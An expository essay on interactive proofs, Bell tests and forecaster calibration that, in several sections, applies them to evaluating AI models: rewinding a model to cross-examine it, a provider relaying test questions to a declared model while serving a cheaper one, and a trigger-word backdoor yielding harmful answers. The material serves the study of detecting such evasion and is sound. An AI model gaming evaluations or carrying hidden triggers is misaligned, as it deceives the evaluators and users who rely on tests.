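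A dishonest verifier might choose the challenge after studying $x$ instead of tossing a coin. A forger can still invent his records easily. The forger guesses the challenge, prepares $x$ to suit it, and runs the verifier's program. If the guess is wrong, the forger restarts the program from the beginning of the round. This takes two attempts per round on average, or forty for twenty rounds.

So someone who only reads the record cannot tell whether the prover knew the secret or made up the record with the verifier. The verifier is in a better position only because he knows that he drew the challenge himself, after $x$ had arrived. Fiat and Shamir write that the random bits he sends contain no information, but their "unpredictability prevents cheating". Similarly, a published transcript of an AI model passing a test is weak evidence for a reader who cannot tell when the evaluator chose the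 questions.

### Letting a hash function choose

Fiat and Shamir also found a way to generate the challenge without the verifier. The prover applies a public hash function, which scrambles its input, to the commitments and a message, and uses the output as the challenge. The prover can't know the challenge before fixing the commitments, and anyone can check the proof later, so the proof serves as a signature on the message.

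However, a cheat can now make repeated attempts in private. She prepares commitments for a guessed challenge, computes the hash, and starts again if it doesn't match. With a 20-bit challenge, each attempt has about a one-in-a-million chance of success. A live verifier would see each failure, but a computer can make a million attempts against a hash function in seconds. Fiat and Shamir therefore raised the length of the challenge from 20 bits to at least 72. How much unpredictability a tester needs depends on how many attempts a cheat can make unseen.

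### Two answers to one commitment

It is not obvious what it means for a machine to "know" a secret, since the machine may store the secret in scrambled form or compute it only when needed. *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity* (Feige, Fiat and Shamir, 1987) gives a definition that doesn't require examining the machine's contents. Roughly, a prover knows the secret if someone who can reset the prover and run it again can obtain the secret from its answers.

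In the example, the experimenter runs the prover until it has sent $x = 15$, sends challenge 0 and gets 13. The experimenter then restores the prover to the moment after it sent 15, a step cryptographers call rewinding, and this time sends challenge 1 and gets 53. Dividing 53 by 13 modulo 77 gives the secret, 10.

Any prover that passes more than half the time after sending a given $x$ must be able to answer both challenges, so rewinding will extract a square root of $v$ from it. The ordinary verifier never rewinds the prover, but because rewinding would work, he can infer from the prover's success that it has the secret in some usable form. Feige and colleagues treat one successful run as only circumstantial evidence of a high success rate, since a cheat may have been lucky. For their version of the scheme, they prove that anyone can pass by luck with the probability given above, and that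 nobody can double this probability without being able to factor $n$.

Rewinding endangers the owner of a real card. In *Identification Protocols Secure against Reset Attacks*, Bellare, Fischlin, Goldwasser and Micali (2001) point out that a thief may be able to restore a smart card to an earlier state by disconnecting its battery, even if he can't read its memory. He can then collect two answers to one commitment and impersonate the owner later. This attack broke most of the efficient schemes for smart cards. A card that reuses an $r$ by mistake is also vulnerable, because an eavesdropper may hear both answers.

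### Rewinding an AI model

People who test AI models can often, in effect, return a model to an earlier state, which a bank clerk can't do with a customer. If the text of a conversation is the only information the model receives, an evaluator can save it at any point and continue it in several ways.

This allows stricter questioning. After a model explains how it reached a result, the evaluator can ask about the first step in one continuation and the fourth step in another, both starting from the same point. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because the second continuation doesn't contain the first question or its answer. An auditor who could do this with the merchant could ask about all 100 ledger entries, and the merchant would answer each question without having heard the others. If the model's answers are partly random, the evaluator can also repeat one question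 from the same point and measure how often each answer comes up.

But rewinding extracts the secret in the Fiat–Shamir scheme only because an equation connects the two answers, and no such equation exists for a model's aims. A contradiction between two continuations shows that at least one answer is wrong, but agreement doesn't show that the model is honest, because it could be telling the same lie in both.

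Rewinding doesn't remove the signs of a test either, because every continuation begins with the saved text and any cue in it.

To reset a model, the evaluator must also restore anything the model can access, such as files it has written. Someone who uses a company's model over the internet can resend the visible conversation, but usually can't confirm that the company's system has kept nothing else.

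### Passing the challenge to someone else

An attacker can answer a challenge without having the secret by relaying the challenge to a device that has it. Many newer cars unlock when the key comes near, without the driver pressing a button. To steal one, a thief holds a radio relay at the owner's front door while a second relay sits next to the car. The relays carry the car's challenge to the key inside the house and the correct response back to the car, which then unlocks. Vehicle thefts in the UK rose by 56% in 2017, though Anderson notes that about half of the high-value thefts seem to have involved a device plugged into the car's diagnostic port instead of a relay.

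The relay trick is older than keyless cars. Anderson repeats the mathematician John Conway's remark that anyone can get at least a draw against a chess grandmaster by post by playing two grandmasters at once, one as white and one as black, and passing the moves between them. Anderson also tells of Cuban pilots who supposedly got through South African air defenses in the 1980s by relaying the defenders' radar challenges to a South African bomber over Angola, and then bombed a camp in northern Namibia. A former South African officer disputes the story, saying that the identification equipment used no cryptography at the time.

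A zero-knowledge protocol doesn't prevent an impostor from relaying someone else's answers. In *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Bruce Schneier (1996) describes how Mallory can pose as Alice to Bob while Alice is proving her identity to Mallory. He forwards Bob's challenges to her and her answers to Bob. The zero-knowledge guarantee still holds, since Mallory learns nothing about Alice's secret, but he can impersonate her without it.

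One remedy is to time the response. No signal travels faster than light, so if a correct response arrives within 20 milliseconds, someone with the key is within about 2,000 miles. Newer radio chips for cars can measure the key's distance to within 10 centimeters. Another remedy is to tie the response to its purpose. Some banks have customers compute a code from the payee's account number, so that a thief who relays the code can't easily use it to pay someone else.

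Even without a relay, a correct response shows only that the secret was used in the exchange. A thief who has stolen the car key passes every challenge, and so does an owner who plans to use the car for a robbery.

### Is this the model the company declared?

Users of hosted AI models face an identity problem because a company may announce one model and serve another, or change the model's instructions. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether evaluators would notice such changes. They altered one part of a system at a time, such as the model, the system prompt (standing instructions that users usually don't see) or the documents it uses, and collected 7,560 examples from altered and unaltered systems.

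| Judge of the outputs | Accepted from unaltered systems | Accepted from altered systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.7% | 94.1% |

The title overstates the trend a little, because the middle judge, Qwen3-8B, separated the systems slightly better than the rules did. The gap between the two columns is 9.0 points for the rules, 10.6 for Qwen3-8B and 5.6 for GPT-5-nano. None of the three separated the systems well. Su and colleagues designed the alterations to leave most answers correct, and a judge of correctness should accept a correct answer. When they asked GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering, it flagged 54.0% of outputs from unaltered systems and 52.6% of those from systems with an altered prompt.

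The same study also tested fingerprinting, which identifies a model by its answers to 40 selected questions. It picked the right model out of three 76.7% of the time, but it can't detect a changed prompt or document. A dishonest company could also defeat it with a relay, forwarding anything that looks like a test question to the declared model and answering everything else with a cheaper one.

Su and colleagues recommend comparing hashes of the system's parts with a declared list. This caught every change to a listed part, including harmless ones such as a rephrased prompt. It missed changes to unlisted parts, even when those changes altered 33% to 78% of the outputs. A hash is a fixed string, so a dishonest company could repeat the declared one. Su and colleagues leave it to signed records or secure hardware to show that the hash describes the running system.

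### Proofs that particular weights gave an answer

A company can attach a separate cryptographic proof to each answer, so it gains nothing by treating test questions differently. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents such a system. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers set in training. For each request, the company then proves that those weights produced exactly this answer from this prompt. The proof uses the sum-check protocol, with a hash function replacing the verifier as in Fiat and Shamir's signatures.

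Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so a company could cheat by generating many answers from the right weights and sending the one it liked best. To prevent this, in Sable the user supplies a random number, and both sides derive all the random choices from it. A company could still refuse requests until it got a number that suited it, so Solberg suggests that users count refusals.

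Proving 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and costs about 6 cents. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds. If the hash function behaves like a random one, a false proof has about a $2^{-103}$ chance of passing per attempt. Even a cheat who made $2^{60}$ attempts in private would have at most about a $2^{-43}$ chance of success, or one in nine trillion.

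Unlike a Fiat–Shamir card, which can prove its identity any number of times, Sable reveals a little about the model's weights in every proof. Someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the whole model, so Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and handles a model with 400 billion parameters, but according to Solberg, it checks only one token per proof by default and doesn't check random choices.

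A Sable proof applies to a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. On a standard set of texts, this version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. The results of safety tests on the original may therefore not hold for this version, and evaluators would have to test it directly. If they do, a valid proof assures users that they are getting the weights the evaluators tested.

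A valid proof doesn't assure users that the committed weights are safe. In one of Su and colleagues' experiments, a hidden instruction in the system prompt took effect only when a trigger word appeared. The altered system made the same decisions as the original on every ordinary test, but gave harmful answers to 81% of questions that contained the trigger. Comparing hashes exposed this change, and Sable would too, because the user must see the full prompt to check the proof. But if training had put the same trigger into the weights before the developer committed to them, the hashes would match, and every harmful answer would come with a valid proof.

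## Bell tests: how much prediction a test can tolerate

A cheat can defeat the Fiat–Shamir scheme by predicting the challenge, and otherwise has to rely on luck. Many real subjects fall in between, because they can predict some of the challenges or have a little information about all of them. Physicists have calculated how much prediction a test can tolerate, using a game for two isolated devices, the physical counterpart of two provers in separate rooms.

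The CHSH game takes its name from John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who in 1969 turned a theorem of John Bell's into a practical experiment. In each round, device A receives a random bit $a$ and device B receives a random bit $b$. Neither receives the other's bit. The devices answer with bits $x$ and $y$, and they win if

$$x \oplus y = a \wedge b.$$

The left side, the XOR of the answers, is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. The right side, the AND of the questions, is 1 only if both questions are 1. So the devices should give different answers when both questions are 1 and equal answers otherwise.

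Suppose the devices follow a plan that they shared beforehand. The plan fixes A's answers $x_0$ and $x_1$ to the two possible questions, and B's answers $y_0$ and $y_1$. To win on all four question pairs, it would need

$$x_0 \oplus y_0 = 0,\quad x_0 \oplus y_1 = 0,\quad x_1 \oplus y_0 = 0,\quad x_1 \oplus y_1 = 1.$$

Each answer appears twice on the left, so the XOR of the four left sides is 0. The XOR of the right sides is 1, so at least one equation must fail. Always answering 0 satisfies three of the four, and since the four question pairs are equally likely, the best plan wins 75% of the time. Choosing a new plan at random in each round can't beat 75% either, because the resulting win rate is an average of the plans' win rates.

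Quantum devices can win 85.4% of the time. Suppose each device holds one photon of an entangled pair and passes it through a polarizer. For a suitable pair, the two results agree with probability $\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the polarizers. A sets its polarizer to 22.5° for question 0 and 67.5° for question 1, and B uses 45° for question 0 and 0° for question 1. The polarizers are 22.5° apart for three of the four question pairs, so the results agree with probability $\cos^2 22.5° = 0.854$. When both questions are 1, the polarizers are 67.5° apart and the results differ with the same probability.

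If the polarizers always had the same angle, the results would always agree, and a shared plan would explain that just as well. The two hypotheses make different predictions only because the tester varies the angles.

### How much leakage a planned strategy needs

If device B knows $a$ as well as $b$, the devices win every round, because A can always answer 0 and B can answer $a \wedge b$. Suppose this happens in a fraction $q$ of rounds, and the devices follow the best plan in the rest. They then win with probability

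$$q + 0.75(1-q) = 0.75 + 0.25q,$$

which reaches the quantum score of 85.4% at $q \approx 0.41$.

The limit exists because even perfect quantum devices lose some rounds. If honest subjects pass a fraction $c$ of rounds and cheats a fraction $s$, a cheat who passes every leaked round matches an honest subject's pass rate when a fraction $q = (c-s)/(1-s)$ of rounds leak. In the graph puzzle, $c$ is 1, so a cheat can't match an honest subject unless every round leaks. A prover who sees the coin 41% of the time passes a round with probability 0.71, but passes twenty rounds in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. In the CHSH game, once 41% of rounds leak, playing more rounds doesn't help distinguish a cheat from an honest subject.

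A much smaller leak is enough if it concerns both questions. Each question pair has a plan that loses only on that pair. Always answering 0, for instance, loses only when both questions are 1. If whatever prepares the devices can, without knowing the questions, choose plans whose losing pair comes up 14.6% of the time instead of 25%, the devices will win the other 85.4%.

Friedman, Guth and colleagues (2018), in *Relaxed Bell Inequalities with Arbitrary Measurement Dependence for Each Observer*, measure such leaks by total variation distance. If the plan depends on only one device's question, the distance between the distributions of plans for its two possible questions must reach 41.4%, as in the simple calculation. If the plan depends on both questions, 13.8% is enough. Someone who saw the plan would then guess correctly which of two question pairs was coming only 57% of the time. The plan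 contains about 0.046 bits of information about the questions, of a possible 2 bits, and Friedman and colleagues conjecture that this is the minimum.

Allowing more questions doesn't necessarily make the game safer. *How much measurement independence is needed in order to demonstrate nonlocality?* (Barrett and Gisin, 2010) considers all the standard measurements on a maximally entangled pair of two-state particles. It shows that a plan can reproduce every result with at most one bit of information about A's question and none about B's, however many questions there are. The proof uses the fact that if the devices could fake the results by exchanging a message during the round, they could also fake them with a plan that already contains the message.

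### A test that tolerates almost any leak

The tester can do better by looking at particular answers instead of the overall score. Pütz, Rosset and colleagues (2014), in *Arbitrarily small amount of measurement independence is sufficient to manifest quantum nonlocality*, use a quantum strategy with the following pattern:

| Questions to A and B | Answers from A and B | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | One time in twelve |
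| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Never |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Never |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Never |

No plan can produce this pattern. To give the answers in the first row, both devices must answer 0 to question 0. The second row then requires B to answer 0 to question 1, and the third row requires the same of A. But then both answer 0 when both questions are 1, which the last row forbids. Any plan that ever produces the first row therefore gives a forbidden answer on at least one other question pair. The test can miss this only if that pair never comes up, so it works as long as every pair has some chance of occurring, however small.

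Suppose whoever prepares the devices can predict each question bit with 90% accuracy. In the CHSH game, the pair of questions on which a plan loses may then come up only 1% of the time, so the devices win 99% of rounds. The other test still works, because every pair of questions has at least a 1% chance of coming up. But real devices make mistakes, and by Pütz and colleagues' inequality, forbidden answers must occur in fewer than about one round in 3,900 for the test to work. A tester can therefore accept more predictable questions only by using more accurate devices.

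Šupić, Bancal and Brunner (2022) showed in *Quantum nonlocality in presence of strong measurement dependence* that a test can work even if the hidden plan completely determines the questions in almost all rounds.

### The Delft experiment

Physicists usually report the score as $S$, which equals $8w - 4$ if the devices win a fraction $w$ of rounds and the four question pairs are equally common. The limit for plans is then $S = 2$, and the quantum limit is $2\sqrt2$, about 2.83.

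Until 2015, every Bell experiment had at least one of two weaknesses. The first was that the devices were too close together, so a signal could carry one device's question to the other before the other answered. The second was that detectors miss many particles, and experimenters counted only the rounds in which both devices answered. Suppose the devices are programmed for a round on the assumption that $a = 0$. If $a = 1$, device A gives no answer and the round isn't counted. If $a = 0$, both devices answer, and B answers as if it had seen $a$. The devices then win every counted round, although A gives no answer in half of all rounds.

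Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, ran an experiment on the Delft University of Technology campus that removed both weaknesses. Each device was an electron in a diamond, and the diamonds were 1,280 meters apart, a distance light takes 4.27 microseconds to cover. A random-number generator chose each question and the device finished its answer within that time, so no signal could carry one device's question to the other before the other had answered.

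To entangle the electrons, each diamond sent a photon to a third laboratory between them. A round counted when detectors there registered the right pattern of two photons. No information about the questions could have reached the third laboratory by then, so the selection of rounds couldn't depend on the questions. About six in a billion attempts succeeded, and collecting 245 rounds took 220 hours.

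The devices won 196 of the 245 rounds, or 80%, and $S$ was 2.42 with a standard error of 0.20. Even devices that remembered all earlier rounds and adapted their plan accordingly would do this well at most 3.9% of the time. That is modest evidence on its own, but two groups obtained comparable results with photons less than three months after this first run, according to *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016), which reports a second run in Delft.

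### Questions from stars and quasars

The Delft result excludes hypotheses in which the random bits became fixed up to 690 nanoseconds before the equipment recorded them. A cause that acted a second earlier could still have influenced both the random-number generators and the devices. To push back the latest time at which such a cause could have acted, physicists used light emitted long ago to choose the questions.

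*Cosmic Bell Test* (Handsteiner 2016) reports the first of these tests, in which light from Milky Way stars determined the questions. A common cause would have to have acted at least about 600 years ago.

Rauch, Handsteiner and colleagues (2018), in *Cosmic Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars*, chose the settings using light that had left two quasars (the very bright centers of distant galaxies) billions of years ago. Two large telescopes on the Canary Island of La Palma each pointed at a different quasar. Between them, a source sent entangled photons to a receiver at each telescope, about 500 meters away on either side. Each receiver used one polarizer angle if the latest photon from its telescope's quasar was redder than a certain wavelength, and another if it was bluer.

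| Quasar pair | Age of the light at A and B, in billions of years | Observing time | $S$ | Standard deviations above the limit for plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.78 and 12.21 | 17 minutes | 2.65 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 3.22 and 12.21 | 12 minutes | 2.63 | 7.1 |

Some of the questions came from sky glow or detector noise instead of a quasar. Rauch and colleagues assumed that the devices could win all of those rounds, which leads to the leakage formula above. By that formula, a plan could reach $S = 2.65$ only if about 32% of rounds leaked. The standard deviations in the table already allow for the local light.

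For the first pair of quasars, a common cause must have acted at least 7.78 billion years ago. This excludes 96% of the region of space and time from which anything could have influenced the experiment. But the test assumes that nothing read or selectively changed the colors of the photons on their way to Earth. It also assumes that the detected photons were a fair sample, an assumption the Delft experiment did not need.

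### Superdeterminism

However old the light is, something earlier may have influenced both the questions and the devices. Superdeterminism is the hypothesis that the hidden variables that determine the answers are correlated with the choice of questions.

Superdeterminism is a stronger claim than ordinary determinism. In a deterministic world, a computer's pseudorandom numbers could still be unrelated to the photons in an experiment, and Bell expected any serious theory to allow this. A correlation alone is not enough to define superdeterminism because, as *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) points out, the same correlation can appear in theories where later measurements influence earlier events.

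No experiment can exclude superdeterminism entirely. If the hidden variables determine the questions as well as the answers, they can reproduce any record, so no Bell test can distinguish superdeterminism from quantum theory. Choosing the questions in a new way doesn't help, because the hidden variables could determine that choice too. Hensen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove when a random bit came into existence.

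Hossenfelder and Palmer (2019) argue in *Rethinking Superdeterminism* that physicists have dismissed the idea too quickly. Quantum mechanics has no physical account of what happens in a measurement, and they want a deeper, deterministic theory that supplies one. They also want the theory to be local, meaning that nothing acts at a distance, so that it fits with relativity. Bell's theorem implies that such a theory has to give up the independence of the questions.

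They also reject the idea that a particle secretly carries information about the experimenter's plans. In a deterministic world, the present state of the universe settles whether a newborn baby will one day climb Mount Everest, but that information isn't inside the baby. The hidden variables may be spread out in the same way. Critics object that the required correlations are wildly improbable, and they reply that this depends on which states are possible. Some chaotic systems settle permanently into a small part of the states that seem open to them. Likewise, some combinations of hidden variables and questions may never occur. Hossenfelder and Palmer think a different kind of experiment could test the idea.

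Shimony, Horne and Clauser made the best-known objection to the idea that a common cause controls the choices in a Bell test in 1976. The same doubt can be raised about any experiment with random choices, such as a drug trial, so accepting it would undermine all experimental results.

A defender therefore has to explain why the correlations appear in Bell tests but not in drug trials. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (Waegell and McQueen, 2025) examines a model whose inventors say it explains this difference. In the model, every point of space contains a copy of an entire universe, and all the copies start in the same state. Each particle's hidden variables therefore include information about every future choice of question. Waegell and McQueen find that the inventors haven't yet shown that the model keeps the correlations out of drug trials,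 and the inventors themselves don't consider it a serious competitor to standard interpretations.

In reply to Hossenfelder and Palmer, Waegell and McQueen also argue that nature systematically deceives observers if its laws rule out experiments that look possible, even if those laws look natural within the theory. They call superdeterminism conspiratorial, but "pre-scientific" rather than unscientific.

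Part of its appeal was that a tiny correlation, such as the 0.046 bits above, could explain the CHSH results. Vieira, Ramanathan and Cabello (2024), in *Test of the physical significance of Bell nonlocality*, show that such a correlation can't explain all quantum experiments. They consider many simultaneous copies of a test like the one in Pütz and colleagues' table. The probability that ideal quantum devices give the first-row answers in at least one copy is 9% for one copy, 61% for ten, and close to 100% for very many. In the limit, a hidden-variable theory can match this only with "complete" superdeterminism or complete action at a distance.

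"Complete" superdeterminism, as used here, is weaker than it sounds because it includes any theory whose hidden variables can rule out even one question pair. In the CHSH game, ruling out each plan's losing pair is enough to win every round. Vieira and colleagues propose an experiment with a finite number of copies, which would exclude more theories as the number of copies grows.

### What a winning score says about the devices

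A score above 75% shows that isolated devices aren't following a plan, provided the questions are unpredictable enough. A score close to 85.4% says much more. In quantum theory, matrices $A_0$ and $A_1$ represent A's two measurements, and $B_0$ and $B_1$ represent B's. With answers written as $+1$ and $-1$, each matrix can be taken to square to the identity, and $S$ is the average of $A_0B_0 + A_0B_1 + A_1B_0 - A_1B_1$. Multiplying out the squares below confirms that

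$$2\sqrt2 - S = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left\langle \left(A_0 - \frac{B_0+B_1}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 + \left(A_1 - \frac{B_0-B_1}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 \right\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average. The average of a square is never negative, so $S$ can't exceed $2\sqrt2$.

If the devices reach this limit, both squares must average zero. On the shared state, $A_0$ then has the same effect as $(B_0+B_1)/\sqrt2$, and $A_1$ has the same effect as $(B_0-B_1)/\sqrt2$. Multiplying these two combinations in opposite orders gives results that differ only in sign, as it does for two polarizer settings 45° apart. Physicists can prove from this property that the devices share a maximally entangled pair and measure it as described above. They call this self-testing because the score alone identifies the state and the measurements, except for differences that no outside test could detect.

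Ben Reichardt, Falk Unger and Umesh Vazirani extended this in 2013 to long series of games. Two devices that keep winning at nearly the quantum rate must hold many separate entangled pairs and measure them one after another as instructed. A tester with no quantum equipment can then direct the devices through a quantum computation and check the result. The tester mixes rounds of the game with steps of the computation so that neither device can tell them apart. A device that departed from its instructions during the computation would therefore also do so in some of the games and lower its score.

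### Random numbers from an untrusted device

The same reasoning can certify that numbers are random. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (Amer, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2025) explains that a supplier could replace a random-number generator with a memory stick of prerecorded random bits. The output would pass every statistical test, but the supplier could predict all of it.

In the CHSH game, answers that someone could predict perfectly would amount to a plan, so they would win at most 75% of rounds. A higher score therefore shows that even the maker of the devices can't predict all the answers. Stefano Pironio and colleagues calculated in 2010 that someone limited by quantum theory can guess A's answer with probability at most

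$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{2 - S^2/4}.$$

The highest possible chance of predicting an answer is 100% at $S = 2$, about 75% at $S = 2.65$ and 50% at the quantum limit. The tester can then condense many partly predictable answers into fewer bits that are almost perfectly random.

In 2025 the US standards agency NIST and the University of Colorado put this into practice with a public service that publishes random numbers from a Bell test. In its first 40 days, it succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts and published 512 random bits after each success.

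The tester needs random bits to choose the questions, and those bits may be imperfect. Suppose someone can predict each bit slightly better than chance, given all the earlier ones. Ordinary computation can't repair a single such source. Taking the XOR of ten bits, for example, doesn't help if the tenth can be biased according to the XOR of the first nine. But Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner proved in 2012 that a Bell test can turn such bits into almost perfectly random ones if their predictability is below a certain threshold. Later work removed the threshold, so any source that isn't completely predictable can in principle be enough.

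### One device and a secret key

A customer who uses a quantum computer over the internet can't check that two devices are isolated. In 2018 Urmila Mahadev showed how a tester can verify a quantum computation on a single device. Her method replaces the second device with the cryptographic assumption that even quantum computers can't efficiently solve learning with errors, a problem involving many linear equations with small random mistakes.

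A related protocol by Zvika Brakerski and colleagues, which certifies random numbers, shows how the idea works:

1. The tester sends a function that gives the same output for exactly two inputs, $u_0$ and $u_1$. A secret key lets the tester find both from the output, but the device can't efficiently find such a pair.
2. The device applies the function to a quantum superposition of all inputs and measures the output. It sends the output to the tester as its commitment, and is left with a superposition of $u_0$ and $u_1$.
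3. The tester tosses a coin and asks either for one of the two inputs or for a certain equation about the bits in which they differ. The secret key lets the tester check either answer.

A quantum device can answer either question but not both, because measuring to answer one destroys the superposition it needs to answer the other. If an ordinary computer could answer each question reliably, the tester could rewind it to the commitment and get both answers. Under the assumption, no efficient computer can produce both, so a device that passes many rounds must be doing something quantum.

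In Mahadev's protocol, the function also hides which measurement the tester is requesting. The kind of function determines which of two measurements the device carries out, and the device can't tell the two kinds apart without the key. Encryption therefore keeps a single device from seeing the question it is answering, much as distance in a Bell test keeps each device from seeing the other's question.

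According to Amer and colleagues, the quantum computers of 2025 still could not run the learning-with-errors protocols for random numbers. A different single-device method worked that year. The tester sends randomly chosen quantum circuits, and the device has to return typical outputs faster than an ordinary computer could calculate them. An experiment with a 56-qubit trapped-ion computer used this method to certify 71,313 bits of randomness. Checking the outputs required supercomputers, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the size of the circuits.

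McGuinness (2026), in *Genuine Certifiable Randomness from a Black-Box*, objects that none of these methods treats the device as a true black box. In a Bell test, the tester has to make sure the two devices can't communicate. In the circuit method, the tester has to assume a limit on the device's computing power, which nobody can check from outside.

McGuinness proposes sending the device a single particle whose state depends on a secret number $\theta$ between 0 and 2, and asking it to estimate $\theta$. If $\theta$ is uniformly random, a device that doesn't measure the particle does best by always answering 1, which gives an average squared error of 1/3. A smaller average squared error over many rounds shows that the device measured the particle, however much computing power it has.

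This removes the limit on computing power, but $\theta$ has to stay secret, and the tester must not send more than one copy of the particle. If $\theta$ leaked in one round out of a hundred, a device that answered 1 in all the other rounds would have an average error of 0.33, just below the maximum allowed, without measuring anything.

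## Testing a forecaster who knows the test

Suppose a self-declared expert announces a probability of rain every day, and a tester who knows nothing about meteorology has to judge from the forecasts and the weather alone whether the expert knows anything. Unlike physicists, who can choose the measurements in a Bell test, the tester cannot choose the weather. A single day provides little evidence, because a 70% chance of rain is compatible with both rain and a dry day.

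Over many days, the tester can check calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, on about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on. If the forecast was $p$ on $n_p$ of $t$ days, and it rained on a fraction $\rho_p$ of those, the calibration score is

$$C = \sum_p \frac{n_p}{t}\,(\rho_p - p)^2,$$

and a score near zero is a pass. Suppose dry and rainy days alternate:

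| Forecast on dry days | Forecast on rainy days | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.01 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.04 |

The second forecaster gets a perfect score with a useless forecast, and scores better than the third, whose forecasts are far more informative. Still, some people do fail the test. In their survey *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on optimistic pundits who gave a probability of 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time.

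### Passing without any knowledge

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test whatever the weather does. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature, which picks the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature wins by making it rain whenever the rule gives a probability below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points, and the score is at least 0.25.

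The forecaster can pass the test if he can randomize. One strategy is to use only the values 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and keep a separate record for each. If it has rained too often on his 40% days and too rarely on his 50% days, he picks one of those two values at random as today's forecast. Rain will make the 40% record worse if he picks 40%, but improve the 50% record if he picks 50%. A dry day does the opposite. The weather can't depend on which value he draws, so with suitable odds the expected worsening and improvement nearly cancel. If no record is accurate yet, he can always find a neighboring pair like this, because it can't rain too rarely on 0% days or too often on 100% days. He can make the remaining error as small as he likes by using more closely spaced values.

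The subject now holds the private coin, and it protects him just as it protects a player in matching pennies.

A tester can make the test stricter by also checking calibration on selected days. If the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, rain, rain, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so the forecast fails a check on just the days that follow two dry ones. According to Foster and Vohra, for any list of such checks, even one with every check that a computer could carry out, some randomized strategy eventually passes them all. Such a strategy has some use, because it has to pick up any simple pattern that appears, but the forecaster can adopt it without knowing anything about the weather.

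### Sandroni's theorem

Many other tests share calibration's weakness. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) covers every test that gives its verdict after a fixed number of days. Suppose such a test passes a true expert with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever probabilities govern the weather. Then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about those probabilities has a randomized strategy that also passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, on every possible sequence of weather. In the language of interactive proofs, a test of this kind that is complete for every possible truth has no useful soundness.

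For example, in a two-day test, the forecaster states in advance the probability of each of the four possible outcomes: dry–dry, dry–rain, rain–dry and rain–rain. The tester rejects him only if the outcome he called least likely occurs, and a published rule settles ties. The least likely of four outcomes has a probability of at most 25%, so a true expert passes at least 75% of the time.

An ignorant forecaster picks one of the four outcomes at random, gives it probability 0, and gives each of the others ⅓. Whatever the weather, the probability that he has excluded the actual outcome is ¼, so he passes exactly 75% of the time. He can also express these probabilities as daily forecasts. If he has excluded rain–rain, he forecasts a 33% chance of rain on the first day. For the second day, he forecasts 0% if it rained on the first and 50% if it didn't.

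A longer test is even easier for the ignorant forecaster to pass. Ten days have 1,024 possible outcomes, and both the expert's guaranteed pass rate and the ignorant forecaster's pass rate rise to 99.9%. Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, uses the same strategy against a test that passes anyone whose forecasts gave the actual weather a higher probability than a fixed benchmark did. The ignorant forecaster again passes at least 1,023 times in 1,024. But a true expert is certain to fail if the benchmark is correct, because his forecasts then only match it.

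### The proof as a game

The general proof also uses a game between Nature and the forecaster. Nature picks a law $P$, which gives a probability to every sequence of weather. The forecaster picks a strategy $\zeta$, which may involve drawing his forecasts at random. Let $V(\zeta, P)$ be the probability that he passes.

1. Suppose Nature has to announce $P$ first. The forecaster can simply forecast according to $P$, like a true expert, and he passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.
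2. The minimax theorem of game theory says that in a game like this, where both sides can randomize and one side's gain is the other's loss, announcing a strategy first costs nothing. So
$$\max_\zeta \min_P V(\zeta,P) = \min_P \max_\zeta V(\zeta,P) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$
3. The left side describes a forecaster who has to choose $\zeta$ without knowing $P$. Some strategy therefore passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ under every law, including the laws that make one particular sequence of weather certain.

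The second step still works if Nature chooses secretly among several laws, because a random choice among laws is itself a law. If Nature tosses a coin to choose between a wet climate and a dry one, the result is a single set of probabilities for the weather, and the forecaster in step 1 could have announced exactly those probabilities. The fixed number of days matters because the minimax theorem requires that small changes in $P$ have only small effects on the chance of passing.

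In the short version of the proof in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013), the forecaster's guarantee falls short of $1-\varepsilon$ by an arbitrarily small amount. Sandroni and Shmaya also note that such results prove that a strategy exists but don't show how to construct it.

Paying and fining the forecaster doesn't help the tester either. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, consider a contract that pays the forecaster for his forecasts and fines him if he fails the test. If the payment is \$1,000, the fine is \$5,000, and a true expert fails at most 5% of the time, the expert can expect to gain at least \$750. An ignorant forecaster with the right strategy can expect the same whatever the weather does, so the contract attracts both.

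### A secret choice among tests

All this assumes that the forecaster knows the test. The tester could instead prepare many tests, draw one in secret, and reveal it only at the end. In the graph puzzle, a secret coin flip was enough to defeat a prover with unlimited computing power.

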